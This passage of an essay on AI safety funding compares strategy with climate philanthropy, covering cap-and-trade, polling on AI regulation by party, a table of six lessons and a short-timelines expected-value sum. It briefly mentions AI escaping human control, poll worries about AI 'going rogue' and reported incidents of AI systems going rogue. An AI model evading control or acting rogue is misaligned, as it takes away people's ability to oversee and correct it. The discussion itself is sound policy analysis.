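The campaigner points out that 2024 was the first full year above 1.5°C of warming, which left advocates explaining that they hadn't lost. The campaigner thinks AI, like climate change, may have no cliff edge. Newman mostly agrees, because he expects spam, job losses and automated crime to get worse gradually, but he makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Many AI safety funders worry about exactly that point, so they can't assume AI has no cliff edge just because 1.5°C wasn't one.

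The lesson about China has a similar gap. China once refused binding climate targets and now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, but it earns money from those panels, and restraining AI offers no comparable profit. The campaigner also cites early signs that China takes AI safety seriously, which are better evidence than the climate record.

Another writer on climate governance complained in a 2026 essay that AI safety had learned very little from three decades of climate policy. A reader who works on climate asked what anyone in AI safety should do differently. The writer suggested making tests of AI systems' abilities a legal condition of their release, designing treaties that are costly to leave, and campaigning through existing political networks. The first two ideas came from the Montreal Protocol, which had measurable thresholds and trade penalties for countries that stayed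 out. That 1987 treaty protects the ozone layer, so climate policy may not be the best model for an AI treaty.

Even cap-and-trade can support opposite lessons. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends carbon markets as a model for AI because emissions under the European Union's cap have fallen by roughly 47%. Other policies presumably contributed to that fall. The lessons from Europe and the Senate could both be right, because a cap can reduce emissions once it is law and still be hard to pass.

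### A few companies instead of millions of emitters

Almost everyone burns fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so an AI law would be easier to enforce. It may not be easier to pass, because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise quickly, and the likely losers from the climate bill lobbied more effectively than the likely winners. The number of AI developers may also grow. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling what gets built will then be harder, and that society should also prepare to cope with AI's harms. *Design to Win* left adaptation to climate change out of its budget, and AI safety funders could easily leave out this kind of preparation too.

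Technical research is more useful when there are few developers. A better way of testing AI models can make a difference if five companies adopt it, even without a law, whereas a better way of insulating buildings has to reach millions of owners. Research also keeps most of its value when a bill fails, unlike a campaign for the bill.

Newman explains a limit to this. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and now that they are cheap, people who care nothing about the climate buy them. He doubts that safe AI will ever have this advantage over unsafe AI. A company might drop an expensive precaution as soon as a competitor does, so some research will still need a law requiring companies to apply it.

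Newman also thinks it helps that many people in the AI industry admit the risks, which few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models now want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. But Duke Energy and several oil companies asked for a carbon cap in 2009, and their support didn't win it enough votes. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He said in the autumn that several leading developers had agreed to safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no penalty for breaking them, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

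AI safety also has no settled scientific target. The climate planners began with a limit of two degrees of warming and worked back to tons of carbon dioxide. Newman thinks any similar limit for AI, such as a maximum size for models, would be arbitrary. Without a common measure, funders can't rank all their projects on one list, but they are also less likely to make the same mistake together. Their closest equivalent to a shared target is a date. Climate funders overlooked carbon removal because they counted only what a project could do by 2030. If AI safety funders all come to see 2028 as the decisive year, they may overlook any project that would take until 2030 to work.

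### How partisan is AI?

Climate was a partisan issue well before the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade. AI regulation still has majority support in both parties, according to 2026 polls by Navigator Research (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Reuters/Ipsos, whose results 商傳媒 summarises. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a fourth poll, by the AP-NORC research centre, which asked about the pace of AI development instead.

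| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Navigator | There should be more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Regulation should be stricter | 80% | 61% | 19 points |

Politicians matter more than voters here, because Republican politicians turned against environmental laws before their voters did. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The similar averages on most issues are encouraging for funders who want a bipartisan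 law. But the ratings count public statements as well as votes, and politicians risk much less by making a statement than by voting.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Two other polls from September 2026 had opposite results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reports a significant Democratic lead.

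The parties differ over some remedies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans wanted limits on building data centres. A Fox News poll in May found that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

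A funder who wants to keep the support of both parties therefore has reason to prefer campaigns for safety tests to campaigns for a treaty. But if only a treaty would prevent the worst outcomes, it would be a mistake to avoid the subject just because it divides people.

People can also support regulation without caring enough to vote on it. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI drove the votes of only 1% of people in the midterms, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor may also be accurate, because a voter can have several major factors but only one deciding issue. Politicians have more to fear from the 1%, who might switch sides over AI, than from most of the 56%.

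Pollsters' questions also affect which dangers seem to worry people most. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% were concerned about job losses and only 27% about AI going rogue, the lowest figure for any worry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw a threat to workers, but 62% also feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity. Jobs ranked higher in both, but a funder who had seen only Anthropic's survey might wrongly conclude that voters won't listen to a warning about losing control of AI.

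### Six lessons and their conditions

The following table applies the same check to the main lessons that critics draw from climate philanthropy.

| Candidate lesson | Condition it rests on | Does AI safety meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on one law | Many grants lose their value if the same vote fails | Partly. Work on federal policy depends on Congress, but most technical research and training does not |
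| Pay for outside pressure | The deciding legislators fear organised voters, and the cause has few of them | Probably. Many voters want regulation, but few belong to a group that works for it |
| Avoid a single coordinator | Donors with different views must follow one plan | Not yet. One couple supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, but outside donors are joining |
| Keep several independent funders | One mistaken judgement can leave a good idea without money | Yes, more than in climate |
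| Publish failures | Funders can recognise a failure, and others face similar choices | Partly. They can see that a bill failed or a group closed, but not whether the risk fell |
| Plan for repeal | Opponents may win power before the law has strong defenders | Unclear until a law passes, and less likely if Republicans vote for it |

The case for several funders is the strongest in the table because it depends little on the analogy. Relying on one funder's judgment carries much the same dangers in any field, and AI safety has one funder far larger than the others. The case for outside pressure is weaker than its "probably" suggests because, even if AI meets the condition, nobody has shown that more organising would have saved the climate bill.

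A "no" in the last column would not mean that the opposite strategy is wise. For example, Coefficient Giving has avoided the quarrels between donors that hurt ClimateWorks, but it could still misjudge a whole area of research.

Obsolescence may be a bigger threat to AI laws than repeal. A power plant standard can stay useful for decades, while a law that names particular tests for AI models might be out of date within two years. Funders may need to pay for people who keep the rules current as well as people who defend them.

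### If there are only a few years

Newman's advice to build slowly is hardest to apply if AI soon becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He wrote in 2023 that the disruption of the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle, and that the really serious risks would come later. Some people inside AI companies now think those risks are close. Hashim and Irwin report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems will probably become able to build their own successors in 2027, a year earlier than he used to think. Clark has an interest in AI looking powerful, but he also sees evidence that outsiders don't.

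Suppose a funder can pay for a two-year campaign that does one unit of good, or spend the same sum on a ten-year effort to build a movement, which does three units if it has time to finish. If there is only a 25% chance of having ten years, and an unfinished movement is worthless, the long effort is worth

25% × 3 = 0.75 units,

and the campaign is better. The movement wins only if the chance of having ten years is above one in three.

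But half-built movements are rarely worthless. If an unfinished one still does 0.4 units of good, the long effort is worth

25% × 3 + 75% × 0.4 = 1.05 units,

which is slightly better than the campaign. So the choice depends partly on what a new group can achieve in its first two years, and a funder can ask every applicant about that.

The 2026 election suggests that public concern, at least, can grow very fast. Navigator asked people to pick the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% picked AI, rising to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Hashim and Irwin link the backlash to a series of incidents in which AI systems went rogue. Hashim now expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. The rise in concern did not come from a slow-building movement, though existing safety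 groups were in a position to use it.

Concern can also fade fast. Public worry about climate change fell steeply after mid-2007, two years before the House voted on cap-and-trade. *Notes from the other existential risk* uses the writer Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. The campaigner thought in the summer of 2026 that AI safety had the ideas but not the movement. Without people to keep up the pressure, the press turns to other stories after each incident.

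Social media is another discouraging precedent. The journalist Casey Newton points out that Congress never meaningfully regulated social media companies despite years of public anger after 2016, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead. AI may be going the same way, since eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over alleged harm to children, modeling their case on one against Meta.

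Voters changed their minds about AI within months, but it usually takes longer to build groups that can visit a senator's office year after year. Health Care for America Now avoided this delay by linking groups that already had members. Whether or not it changed the result on health reform, it shows that a national coalition can form this way in about two years. The recommendation that AI campaigners use existing political networks is based on much the same idea.

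A funder who expects transformative AI soon could therefore pay for staff to work on AI inside unions, churches and parents' groups, instead of recruiting members from scratch. Those groups would bring their own concerns. According to the climate campaigner, the loudest applause at a recent United Nations meeting on AI was for an appeal about AI's effects on children. A parents' group might accept a bill that protected children from chatbots but dropped the safety tests for advanced models, and the funder would have to decide beforehand whether to accept that risk.
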